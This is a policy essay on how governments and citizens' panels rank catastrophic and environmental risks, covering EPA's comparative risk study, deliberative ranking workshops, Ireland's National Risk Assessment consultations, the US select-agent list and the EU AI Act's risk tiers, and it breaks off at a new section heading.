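The head of the agency's policy analysis office described the work in a conference paper, *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987). About 75 managers and specialists worked for nine months in four groups, covering cancer, other health risks, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as haze and damaged materials. They kept the four rankings separate, and no problem ranked high in all four or low in all four. The table compares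 their results with national polls from the time.

| Problem | EPA staff | Public concern |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High |
| Common air pollutants | High for most kinds of harm, or at least medium for all | High |
| Water pollution | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | High |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health, low for ecology and welfare | Medium |
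| Indoor air pollution | High for health, low for ecology and welfare | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | Low |

The staff's own ranking was based largely on judgment. For example, they had reasonable data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants but had to guess whether hundreds of less-studied chemicals made the whole problem much larger. They also had to decide whether to discount harm in the distant future.

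The two groups also answered somewhat different questions. The staff ranked the risk that remained with existing controls in place, while someone who told a pollster that water pollution was a serious concern may have meant that those controls should stay. Morgenstern accepted that some risks were low because the agency had worked hard on them, so the mismatch between risk and effort was not always a mistake. The GAO, Congress's auditor, attributed part of the mismatch to a dozen or so environmental statutes, each with its own standards, which left the agency little freedom to move resources towards the larger risks.

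The staff had also agreed to ignore whether people take a risk voluntarily, how familiar it is and whether it falls on people fairly, which are among the things the public cares about most.

### What people count besides deaths

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied why lay people and experts disagree about risk. In one experiment, they compared both groups' risk ratings for 25 activities and technologies with technical estimates of the yearly deaths from each. The experts' ratings followed these estimates closely, much more so than the public's.

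A later study of some 90 activities helps explain the difference. According to *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article, people dreaded the risks of nuclear power and saw them as involuntary, uncontrollable, unknown, unfairly distributed and potentially catastrophic. Cars kill far more people every year but raised few of these concerns. People considered dynamite deadly but fairly controllable. They saw the risks of microwave ovens as delayed and poorly known, but voluntary and unlikely to be catastrophic.

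Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, considered this lay idea of risk richer than the experts'. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, added that well-intended policies may fail if regulators don't understand how people think about danger.

Some of the public's concerns matter more than others when ranking catastrophic risks. Catastrophic potential clearly belongs in the score. Nuclear war killed no one last year, but people who fear it are considering how many it could kill, which a count of last year's deaths leaves out. Whether people chose a risk is a matter of fairness. It may justify regulating a factory more strictly than a ski slope, but it doesn't help a planner estimate how many people would die. Novelty is a reason to widen the range around an estimate, but not necessarily to raise the central estimate.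 Dread is the hardest to judge, because it can come from a sound sense of how bad things could get or just from a vivid image.

People can also feel little dread about the most serious risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of human extinction from AI have not produced lasting public engagement because people are reluctant to think about death, have a poor grasp of exponential growth, and see no link to their own lives. If they are right, a public ranking could put nuclear power too high and extinction too low because nuclear power is much easier to picture.

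### Expecting war in Britain

Public judgments can also change quickly. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) collected answers from 10,791 adults between 27 February and 11 May. The table shows how many thought each emergency was likely or very likely to affect their local area within two years.

| Emergency | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
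| Severe storm | 55% | 51% |
| Extreme cold | 48% | 46% |
| Extreme heat | 42% | 42% |
| Cyber attack on critical infrastructure | 39% | 42% |
| Flooding that might force evacuation | 32% | 32% |
| War | 19% | 28% |
| Terrorist attack | 20% | 25% |

The rise in the share of people expecting war is far too large to be chance, which would typically shift the figure by about one point between samples of this size. A change in who answered cannot explain it either. The Cabinet Office recruited respondents from online panels, and the share who reported having no qualifications rose from 1% to 11%, probably in part because the question about qualifications was new. But even if all of those extra people had expected war, they would have raised the total only to about 27%.

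Comparing these figures with the national register can't show whether the public overrates war or underrates something else, because the 28% is the share of respondents who called war likely, not a probability. If every respondent gave war a 30% chance, probably none would call it likely and the published figure would be zero. If they all gave it 60%, the figure would be close to 100%.

The respondents were also thinking about where they live rather than the whole country. If a flood hits one town every year, flooding is certain nationally but unlikely for almost every resident. Respondents judged impact by the effect on their own health and their ability to carry on as normal, whereas officials score harm to the whole nation. War ranked first for personal impact, with 68% expecting a large or very large effect, followed by a pandemic at 60%.

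Those impact answers are another reason for caution. The share expecting a large personal impact from a flood rose from 43% to 50% in a year, and the figures for extreme heat, extreme cold and animal disease all rose by at least five points. It seems unlikely that all of these risks worsened at once, so the increases more likely reflect general unease or a somewhat different set of respondents.

The Cabinet Office runs the survey to guide its advice to the public, and the main users are the officials who give that advice. It helps them to know what people expect, whether or not people are right. One result is relevant to catastrophic risks, since 69% of respondents agreed that it is important to prepare for unlikely emergencies and only 7% disagreed. A government that spends money on unlikely dangers may therefore have more public support than the ranking of people's worries suggests.

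### Ranking after study and discussion

Most people answer a survey like this without having read about the risks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to know how people would rank risks after reading about them. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) considered ranking a promising way to gather public input, but found that earlier exercises had described risks inconsistently. Nobody had checked whether a second group would produce the same ranking.

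EPA's *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* explains the team's method, in which experts describe the risks and groups of ordinary people, chosen somewhat like a jury, rank them. A later version takes five or six hours.

1. Experts write a short summary sheet for each risk. Every sheet covers the same attributes, such as average deaths per year, the most deaths in a single event, and how well scientists understand the risk.
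2. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks alone.
3. Each participant then ranks the attributes by importance. The organisers calculate the order of risks that those choices imply, and the participant compares it with the first ranking and may revise it.
4. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking.
5. Each participant ranks the risks once more in private and is free to disagree with the group.

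The third step can expose inconsistencies between people's stated priorities and their rankings. Suppose someone says that deaths matter most but ranks oil spills first. The calculated order will put oil spills near the bottom because they kill few people. The person can then move oil spills down, or realise that they care more about damage to nature than they had said.

The team first tried the method on 22 health and safety risks at an invented middle school. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports a test with 218 professional risk managers. Individuals and groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most, and the direct and calculated rankings usually matched fairly well. Both kinds of agreement were weaker for a set of "high-variance" risks.

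In autumn 2012, 26 members of the public ranked ten threats to the United States, in one workshop in Pittsburgh and two in Santa Monica. The researchers used more than 400 technical reports to write the sheets, which covered 17 attributes. The table lists the threats by participants' average final ranking and shows where each group had placed them.

| Threat | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Order by expected deaths |
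|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hurricanes | 4 | 3 | 2 | Joint 4 |
| Earthquakes | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tornadoes | 6 | 6 | 4 | Joint 4 |
| Terrorist nuclear explosion | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Terrorist bombings | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Toxic chemical accidents | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Oil spills | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Anthrax attacks | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Cyber attacks on infrastructure | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

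The correlations between pairs of groups range from 0.78 to 0.88, which is high for three groups of strangers.

Participants' average final ranking put nuclear terrorism and anthrax three places lower than a ranking by expected deaths would, and bombings only one place higher, so fear of terrorism does not seem to have driven the results. The Department of Homeland Security seemed more preoccupied with terrorism than the participants were. Of the six main drivers of risk in its strategic review, four concerned terrorism and one concerned natural disasters. EPA staff had wanted to move money away from what the public feared, but in this case the informed participants' ranking was closer to the casualty estimates than Homeland Security's priorities were.

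People within each group also came to agree more. The next table gives the average correlation between two participants' rankings before and after the process, including results from other studies that used the method.

| Study | First ranking | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Invented school, 2001 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Health and environmental risks, 2004 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2010 | 0.17–0.52 | 0.45–0.93 |
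| China, 2011 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| US threats, group 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| US threats, group 2 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| US threats, group 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Agreement generally rose after discussion, although the rise in the second American group was small enough to be chance. People may have agreed more because they had learned something or because they wanted to fit in. In the American workshops, participants' final rankings followed the group's ranking (a coefficient of 0.66) more than their own first rankings (0.36). Participants reported that they felt free to disagree, scoring this 5.2 out of 6, but people are not always aware of social pressure. A better test would give some participants the sheets without the discussion and measure how far their rankings converged.

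The researchers also checked whether recent news had distorted the rankings. Hurricane Sandy struck between the first and second workshops, but they found no evidence that it changed how people ranked hurricanes. With only 26 participants, they could easily have missed a modest effect. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) made a stronger comparison, between rankings from this method and a nationally representative survey. The deliberative rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias.

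A project in Vermont suggests that informed citizens can also rank risks much as experts do. In an informal survey, residents feared contaminated drinking water most, and indoor air pollution and radon least. A varied committee of citizens then spent a year studying the state's environmental problems. It placed indoor air pollution and radon among the highest risks, much as the EPA's staff had, and drinking water in the middle. The state's budget still followed the survey more closely than the committee's ranking.

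The deliberative method ranks risks without showing how far apart they are, which limits its use for spending decisions. First and second place could be nearly equal or differ by a factor of a hundred. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* reports that officials at the Department of Homeland Security found the method insufficient for their purposes for this reason. Organisers could partly solve the problem by asking participants how much more one risk concerns them than the next. They could also publish tiers, since the 2012 averages fell fairly naturally into high, moderate and low concern.

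### Who should have the final say

Cremer and Kemp make the most ambitious case for democratic input into the study of existential risk. They argue that the field's most influential work rests on a view few people hold, that an enormous number of possible future lives outweighs almost everything else. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes this view. Counting those future lives can determine whether asteroids rank above supervolcanoes.

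Cremer and Kemp also fear that experts trying to prevent a catastrophe will recommend something dangerous. Their main example is Nick Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance as a defence against technologies that could destroy civilisation. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they then kept. Cremer and Kemp expect ordinary citizens to reject such measures, and would send the field's policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies for approval.

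Their most contestable claim is that democracy would also improve the factual judgments. They rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group can outperform a less diverse one whose members are individually more accurate. A simple rule about averages shows how that can happen:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error − variance of the estimates.

Suppose a danger will kill 100 people. Three specialists who trained together all estimate 120, so their average is wrong by 20. Three lay people estimate 40, 100 and 190. Two of them are much further off than any specialist, but their average is 110, which is wrong by only 10, because the high and low errors partly cancel.

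Errors cancel only if people err in different directions. If all three lay people have seen the same alarming reports and estimate 200, 250 and 300, their average is wrong by 150. The rise in the number of Britons expecting war suggests that the public often reacts to the same news. Specialists share sources and assumptions too, but that is a better reason to consult specialists from other fields and countries than to ask the public how often volcanoes erupt.

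Cremer and Kemp reply to the charge that the public is careless by noting that citizens are often more cautious than their governments. They cite low public support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change. They also mention the complaint that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. These examples show that people care about large risks, but caution about one technology can increase another risk, for example if a country closes nuclear plants and burns more coal.

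The opposing case is that specialists should establish the facts and, if the goal is to reduce as much risk as possible with a fixed budget, also do most of the ranking. A technical comparison of possible actions would probably serve that goal better than a public ranking of dangers. But this argument depends on everyone already agreeing on the goal. The EPA's staff declined to say whether cancer was worse than a ruined wetland, and they could not have settled that question with toxicology.

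Most of the evidence favours a middle position, in which specialists estimate what could happen and the public decides how much each kind of harm should count. The National Academies' *Deliberation*, a chapter of a book on describing risks, treats analysis and deliberation as complementary ways of understanding a risk. Boyd and Wilson's proposal for public debate about discount rates has a similar aim. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the science of catastrophes from the ethics of extinction as far as possible, but they want a wider range of people to take part in both.

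For example, suppose Risk C kills 1,000 people every year, and Risk D has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing five million, or 500 expected deaths a year. C ranks first if all deaths count equally. But a citizens' panel might decide that deaths in a catastrophe should count for more, because a disaster on that scale also destroys the institutions that would help the survivors. D would rank first if the panel gave each of those deaths more than twice the weight of a death from C.

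The difficulty is that the specialists may not know D's probability to within a factor of ten.

| Yearly chance of D | Expected deaths | Weight at which D overtakes C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.2 |

A panel that chose a weight of three would rank D first on the middle and highest estimates but not on the lowest. Even after the public has chosen the weight, the order depends on which specialist is right.

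Something similar happened in the American workshops. The three groups ranked nuclear terrorism first, third and sixth, and individual rankings were spread almost evenly from top to bottom. Participants disagreed mainly about likelihood rather than values. Some thought such an attack very unlikely because no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, while others thought it almost inevitable in the long run because weapons keep spreading and improving. They couldn't settle this from their sheets, which gave nuclear terrorism the widest range of estimates of the ten threats. Many global catastrophic risks have ranges at least as wide. For these, a body would do better to ask a panel only for weights and then calculate the ranking for each plausible probability. Otherwise the ranking will mix the panel's values with its guesses about the facts, and nobody will be able to separate the two.

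The two cannot be completely separated, because whoever writes the sheets makes some choices about values. The American researchers chose ten threats from lists of hundreds, and decided to show both average yearly deaths and the deaths in the worst single event. If they had shown only the average, participants could not have given extra weight to catastrophes. A panel should therefore be able to ask for an attribute that the experts left out.

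### Citizens' panels on AI

Some of the most recent panels and proposals concern AI. In November 2025, the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held an assembly with the University of Geneva and Demoscan. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that the organisers first surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, then brought a panel together in person for four full days. They tried to make the panel as diverse and representative as possible. The centre wanted the members' perceptions, concerns and expectations, and concrete proposals for political authorities. This task suits citizens, but it differs from placing AI on a list of risks with pandemics and nuclear war.

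*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* largely agrees with the middle position. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept to pursue those values. They work slowly, which helps with such questions but would be a serious drawback in diagnosing an urgent technical failure.

Several groups want the public to have a larger role in AI governance. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026) announced a report with recommendations for the Scottish and UK governments. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes connecting local deliberation with global meetings on AI. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) calls for a global assembly chosen by lot, whose members would serve at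 most two or three years and be available for several hours each week.

A commitment that long would probably undermine the lottery. Many people with small children or two jobs would decline, and people who already worry about AI would be more likely to accept. Organisers can correct for age, sex and education by drawing replacements from the same groups, but correcting for interest in the subject is much harder. The shorter American workshops had a related problem, because most participants had answered online advertisements offering $100.

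Nobody yet knows how well such panels work for catastrophic risks. The National Academies admitted that many of their own examples of public deliberation had never been carefully evaluated, and that there was no clear definition of success. The Carnegie Mellon researchers gave several groups the same material and compared their rankings, a test that others could copy. A government could run three panels at once for a fraction of the cost of its risk assessment. It would have some reason to trust the rankings the panels agreed on, and any disagreements, such as the one panels have had over nuclear terrorism, would show it which evidence to improve first.

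## How public submissions enter a periodic review

In a public consultation, anyone can tell the government that a risk is missing or doesn't belong, whereas members of a citizens' panel mostly discuss the risks that its organisers give them. Governments differ widely in how they decide what to do with these suggestions and how much they explain their decisions.

### Ireland's open list

The Irish government created its National Risk Assessment after the financial crisis of 2008–09, partly to guard against groupthink. It had promised in September 2013 to publish one every year, according to the parliamentary record *Dáil Éireann Debate* (Oireachtas, 2015). The Department of the Taoiseach (the prime minister's office) leads a group of officials from every department. They draft a list of about 25 risks, ask the public what to add or drop, and publish a final version.

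The Irish Government's *National Risk Assessment 2021/2022* (2022) lists risks without scores and states that their order implies nothing about their importance. A submission therefore can't raise or lower a risk's rank. It can only persuade officials to add, remove, merge, split, move or rename an entry, or to change the text underneath.

Ireland has a second assessment, led by the Department of Defence, which does place emergencies on a risk matrix. The public had less say in that one. According to the OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, people took part through a survey, rating 22 risks that experts had already chosen.

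The open list received more than 650 submissions in 2019, according to the Irish Government's *National Risk Assessment Consultation Submissions 2019*, but only 51 organisations, politicians and individuals responded in 2021. The 2021 consultation ran from late July to early September, so summer holidays may explain part of the fall.

More submissions did not lead to more changes. Most people who wrote in 2019 agreed with the draft, and the only new title the government mentions is "Risk of overheating", which replaced "Loss of competitiveness". In 2021, officials added inflation after the consultation and merged a risk about international tax into one about public finances.

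It is hard to tell whether the public caused even those changes. Some respondents in 2021 warned about inflation, but officials say they also updated the list for events since July. Prices were rising quickly that autumn, so officials might have added inflation without any submissions.

Rejected suggestions are easier to trace. In 2021, one respondent wanted infrastructure to have its own entry. Officials declined, noting that infrastructure already came up under climate change, housing and capacity constraints. Two years later, the draft list in the Department of the Taoiseach's *National Risk Assessment 2023* included "Supply chain and capacity constraints", which became "Capacity constraints and infrastructure deficits" in the final version. By 2024, "Infrastructure deficits" had its own entry. The respondent may have recognised the risk before officials did, or officials may have reached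 the same view for other reasons.

Other submissions had no visible effect on the risk titles. In 2023, climatechange.ie's *Submission on the Irish National Risk Assessment’s Draft List of Strategic Risks* asked for entries on dependence on economic growth, stress-related illness and corporate tax policy. The final list had the same 25 risks as the draft, with several renamed. The submission challenged the government's idea of economic success. Since the process is designed to prevent groupthink, the government should respond to this sort of objection, even if it rejects it.

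For the Irish Government's *National Risk Assessment 2024*, the department used the previous year's list as its draft and gave people less than four weeks to comment. The final list has 24 entries. The table shows the main changes.

| Change | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Inflation and higher interest rates | |
| Added | | Loss of competitiveness |
| Split | Armed conflict, terrorism and hybrid threats | Armed conflict and terrorism; hybrid threats |
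| Merged, and moved from environmental to societal | Pandemics; antimicrobial resistance | Pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and zoonosis |
| Merged | Data flows, storage and security; cybersecurity | Cybersecurity and data |
| Moved from economic to technological | Secure energy supply | Energy security |
| Moved from societal to technological | Digital exclusion | Digital exclusion |
| Renamed | Disruptive technology | Artificial intelligence and other advanced technologies |

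The title "Loss of competitiveness", which officials had changed after the 2019 consultation, returned to the list. The government said it had updated the list in response to both submissions and recent events, so again we can't tell from the titles alone which of the two led to the changes.

AmCham Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024), a submission written for US companies in the country, asked for entries on skills shortages and air connections, but the final list has neither. It also objected to how the government's assessment described economic risks, such as the concentration of foreign investment in a few sectors. The entry on that risk was called "Concentration in Ireland's enterprise mix" in 2023 and "Ireland's enterprise mix" in 2024.

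This could be a coincidence, since the word "concentration" was also missing from the 2023 draft. But AmCham's members account for a large part of that concentration. If wording becomes softer after an interested group asks for the change, readers should be able to find out why.

The 2024 edition is the latest. In March 2026, The Irish Times' *Government has not published risk assessment since 2024 despite rising global tensions* (2026) reported that Ireland had skipped a year for the first time apart from the pandemic. The Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, said that the 2024 list remained valid and that a new one should appear later in the year. None had appeared by 12 October, according to The Irish Times' *No national risk assessment published for more than two years* (2026). The public can't comment until a draft is published. The OECD notes that no Irish law requires either of the country's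 assessments, though EU rules require the results of the Defence one.

### The American list of dangerous germs

American law sets a timetable for reviewing the list of "select agents", which are germs and toxins that could pose a severe threat. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed agent, such as anthrax bacteria, must register with the government, have its staff pass security checks and accept inspections.

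Under the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, the health department must review its list at least every two years. The agriculture department does the same for threats to animals and plants, and the two share responsibility for germs that endanger both people and animals. For human health, Congress told officials to consider:

- the effect of exposure on health
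- how contagious the agent is, and how it reaches people
- whether drugs and vaccines against it exist and work
- anything else they find relevant, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people

In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to create a top tier. Tier 1 is for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or devastating damage to the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. It includes the causes of anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents need stronger physical security and must assess whether each person with access is suitable.

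To change the list, the departments normally publish a proposed rule with their reasons, take comments for about 60 days and then publish a final rule. They have to answer significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't, whereas Irish respondents have no comparable protection.

*Brucella* shows how the criteria work. Three species of these bacteria cause a disease that people catch mostly from infected livestock or unpasteurised milk. In 2020, the departments asked for views on taking them off the list. They formally proposed the removal in January 2024 and completed it in January 2025.

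The case for removal is fairly strong. The disease seldom kills people, rarely passes between them and responds to antibiotics. The security rules also made it hard to test vaccines on large animals such as cattle and bison. However, people can catch the disease by breathing in a small number of bacteria, treatment takes weeks, and the US military developed one of the species as a weapon in the 1950s. Congress did not weight the criteria or set a threshold, so two careful officials could read the same comments and disagree.

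The removal also took more than two full review cycles, so a legal duty to review a list on time does not guarantee a quick decision about any one entry.

The departments can add a danger much faster. In November 2021, the health department listed laboratory-made hybrids that combine the virus behind COVID-19 with parts of the original SARS virus that help it cause disease. The rule took effect immediately, and the department invited comments afterwards.

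### The EU's lists of AI uses

The EU's 2024 AI Act sorts some uses of AI into tiers. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, come with strict duties. Banned practices include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Most of the listed uses concern harm to individuals rather than global catastrophes, but the rules for changing the lists are unusually detailed.

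As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether either list needs to change. The Commission can amend the high-risk list itself, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. To add a ban, it has to propose a law, which both the Parliament and the governments must pass.

Citizens and companies have no formal right to propose an entry for the high-risk list. They can lobby the Commission and usually get four weeks to comment on a draft change to the list. Lawmakers also told the Commission's AI Office to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for judging new entries, which could give the public a larger role.

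To join the high-risk list by this route, a use must fall within one of eight areas the Act names, such as education or employment, and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission weighs 11 criteria, including how many people the system could harm, how much they depend on its results and how easily those results can be reversed.

The comparison with existing entries can be read in more than one way. Suppose the listed uses score 3, 6 and 9 for risk, and a new one scores 5. The new use qualifies if the Commission compares it with the lowest-scoring entry, but not if it compares it with the average. Under the first reading, one low-risk entry would also lower the threshold for every later candidate.

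Removing a use from the list is harder than adding one. The Commission must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not reduce people's overall protection. As with hysteresis, a use that only just qualified doesn't leave the list after a small fall in its estimated risk.

Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. The amendment banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A high-risk use can therefore be in the right tier for years before that tier's protections apply.

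### Britain's expert challenge and the OECD's consultation

British officials have experts challenge the National Risk Register instead of publishing a draft for public comment. The government asked for public views on its wider resilience strategy and published a summary of its response, with statistics on who replied. But advice about strategy is different from a proposal to add a particular risk, so someone who thinks the register has a gap needs another way to raise it.

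*Calling for changes to the national risk register* (Berry, 2026) describes a letter that four MPs from different parties (Berry, Clive Lewis, Victoria Collins and Ben Lake) sent in April to a senior minister and the chairs of two parliamentary committees. They asked for new entries in the register on Britain's lack of digital sovereignty, meaning control over the digital systems the country depends on.

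The register published in July had new entries on damage to data infrastructure, a related subject, but this doesn't show that the letter led to them. Less than 12 weeks passed between the letter and the register, which is very little time to write a scenario, score it and put it before experts. Officials had probably started work on the entries before the MPs wrote.

From 13 January to 14 February 2026, the OECD invited public comments on a draft revision of its 2014 recommendation on how governments should handle critical risks (OECD, 2026). By critical risks, it means those with the most serious consequences for societies and economies. Officials, businesses, researchers and citizens could reply. The draft covers how governments identify and assess risks, prepare for unexpected crises and account for their decisions.

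The OECD said that public comments might change the text, but did not promise to answer each one. A committee has to approve the final draft before the OECD's Council can adopt it. The recommendation would not bind governments, although countries that sign up are expected to do their best to follow it. Any country could go further and give its citizens a clear way to propose a change.

### A timetable with an emergency route

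A sound procedure starts with a fixed date for the next edition, preferably set in law. People can then gather evidence in time, and everyone can see if the government is late. A government that misses the date should have to explain the delay and keep accepting submissions in the meantime.

Submissions are most useful before the experts finish scoring. By the time officials have a full draft, they have written scenarios and negotiated with other departments, so adding a new risk means a lot of extra work. Ireland's 2024 review started from the last published list, which avoids some of this work because people can comment before officials settle on a new list. A review body could ask the public to suggest new risks at that stage and to comment on the scores later.

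Even a punctual review can be slow to catch a new danger. If dangers appear at random times, editions come out every *T* months and submissions close *c* months before publication, the average wait is

T/2 + c.

In 2021, Ireland published its final list about three months after submissions closed. With the same delay, the average wait would be nine months for an annual list, 15 months for a list published every two years, and more than five years for a ten-year cycle like that of the American catastrophic risk assessment.

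An emergency route shortens the wait. The American rule on hybrid viruses is a good model because officials acted first and took comments afterwards. An emergency entry could expire after six months unless the body confirms it in the normal way, so that temporary decisions don't become permanent through neglect. Removals can usually wait for the regular review, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger.

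Someone also has to notice when an emergency entry is needed. Irish departments report on emerging risks at each meeting of the government's emergency planning task force, and must recommend whether to remove each risk, keep watching it or move it into the formal assessment. The system officially defines an emerging risk as one likely to arrive in the medium to long term, a definition the OECD criticises. Some dangers arrive within days, so a body should also let outside specialists ask for an emergency review.

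### Separating evidence from preference

Most consultations give people a blank space in which to write whatever they like. Officials then have to work out which parts are facts they can check and which are views about what matters. A better form would ask for these separately:

1. Which entry should change, and should the body add, drop, merge, split or move it?
2. What could happen, how likely is it and how much harm would it do?
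3. What evidence supports this, and where can officials find it?
4. Why should this kind of harm count for more or less than it does now?
5. Would you or your organisation gain or lose from the change?

AmCham's submission contains several of these. Of its members that had applied for planning permission, only 4% received a decision within three months, while 15% waited more than two years. Officials could compare this evidence about delays with the planning authorities' records. Every company it surveyed said that a reliable supply of skilled workers was important for keeping jobs in Ireland. That is useful evidence of what employers want, but it doesn't show how likely a shortage is or how much damage it would do. The request for softer wording about foreign investment would belong under the fifth question, next to a statement of AmCham's interest.

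The same split would help with digital sovereignty. Specialists should work out how many hospitals depend on a single foreign cloud provider, but whether Britain should pay more for systems it controls is a political choice.

Specialists should check the second and third answers. The fourth shows which values people hold, but not how many people hold them, because respondents choose to take part and some may belong to a campaign. A representative survey or a citizens' panel can better measure how widely a value is held. A single submission can still be valuable if it raises a kind of harm that nobody had considered.

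A form with too many questions would put off people who have useful local knowledge but little time. Only the first two questions need to be compulsory. A nurse who has seen a new pattern of infections should be able to report it without citing a journal article, and officials can follow up on promising reports themselves.

### A test for moving a risk

Before it opens the consultation, the body should publish what would persuade it to move a risk. Otherwise it can apply a stricter standard to suggestions it dislikes. A good test would specify both which facts matter, as the American criteria do, and roughly how large a risk must be, as the EU's comparison does.

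Suppose a list has an upper tier for risks with at least a 5% chance of catastrophe over some period, and specialists put one risk at 2%. Someone submits new evidence that is three times as likely to exist if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 2:98 to 6:98, a chance of about 5.8%. That is just enough to move the risk into the upper tier if the reviewing body uses a single threshold.

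If 50 people send in the same study, the figure is still 5.8%, because they have supplied one piece of evidence. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise the odds to 18:98, or about 16%. A body should therefore look for new evidence in the submissions rather than count them. Nobody will know that the evidence is exactly three times as likely in one case as in the other, but specialists can say whether it seems weak, moderate or strong, and whether any reasonable reading would put the risk above the threshold.

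Proposals to split or merge risks need a different test, because they don't depend on how large a risk is. British officials add a separate scenario if it would do quite different damage or need different plans. By that standard, Ireland's merger of pandemics with antimicrobial resistance looks doubtful. A pandemic can fill hospitals within weeks, while resistance usually builds up over many years and calls for steps such as using fewer antibiotics. The combined entry makes sense only as a heading for related health problems, and planners would still need to treat the two separately.

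### Answering the arguments

After the consultation, the body should answer each argument in public. This is much less work than answering each submission. If 650 people make 40 different points, officials need to write 40 answers.

In Ireland, the Department of the Taoiseach's *Draft National Risk Assessment 2021/2022* (2021) directs readers to both the original submissions and an official summary of them. The summary lists the parts of the final report where officials incorporated the comments "as appropriate". A reader can therefore see that comments on the economy influenced the text on housing or inflation, but usually not which comment changed which sentence.

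Some of the answers also include very little explanation. Officials said that infrastructure already appeared under other headings, but they said only that the final assessment does not address the risks of personal debt and access to finance. The person who raised the subject could not tell whether officials thought the risk was too small, the evidence was too weak or the subject belonged in another document.

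A useful answer to a submission would include a fair summary of the argument, the decision, the reason for it, and the evidence that could change it. For infrastructure in 2021, officials might have written that they would create a separate entry if shortages began to threaten several sectors at once. Anyone who disagreed would then have known what to send next time, and the change in 2024 would have been easier to understand. Readers could also check whether AmCham's objection contributed to the new title for the enterprise mix.

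Under the American approach, the threat of legal action gives officials a strong reason to take comments seriously, but also a reason to write long, defensive replies and to avoid changing anything until they have covered every objection. A list that only guides planning doesn't need judges to enforce it. Parliament or an independent auditor could instead check a sample of the replies and publish the result.

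### Whether submissions make a list better

Public submissions do not necessarily improve a classification. The Irish government notes that its assessments drew early attention to Brexit, housing shortages and pandemics, but officials write the draft, so the public may have played no part in identifying those risks. A list of 25 broad risks, like a horizon scan, is also likely to include several things that later happen.

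The OECD rates Ireland as "leading" at identifying emerging risks, based partly on the country's variety of sources, regular scanning and consultation. Those are reasons to expect a good list of risks, but the rating doesn't measure how many serious risks the list caught or missed, or how the list would have differed without the consultation.

Ireland's published submissions could provide better evidence if researchers applied the same test of rejected candidates that would suit horizon scans. People who don't know what officials decided could judge how serious each risk proposed in 2019 and 2021 became. If neither the accepted nor the rejected proposals mattered more than the risks officials had listed on their own, the consultation added little, at least in those years. Infrastructure would count in the respondent's favour, although one case proves very little.

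An experiment would be more convincing. A government could give six panels of specialists the same draft and background papers, but show the public submissions to only three of them. Independent reviewers who did not know which panels had read the submissions would then check all six lists for factual errors, missing risks and unsupported scores. This would show whether reading the submissions helped the specialists produce better lists, but not whether the lists predicted catastrophes correctly, which could take centuries to find out.

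## How large numbers of submissions are sorted and checked

Specialists could read all 51 responses to Ireland's 2021 consultation in a few days, but a US regulator once received 22 million comments on a single proposal. Somebody has to sort that many comments before specialists read them, without losing the few with evidence that could change a score.

### What the number of submissions measures

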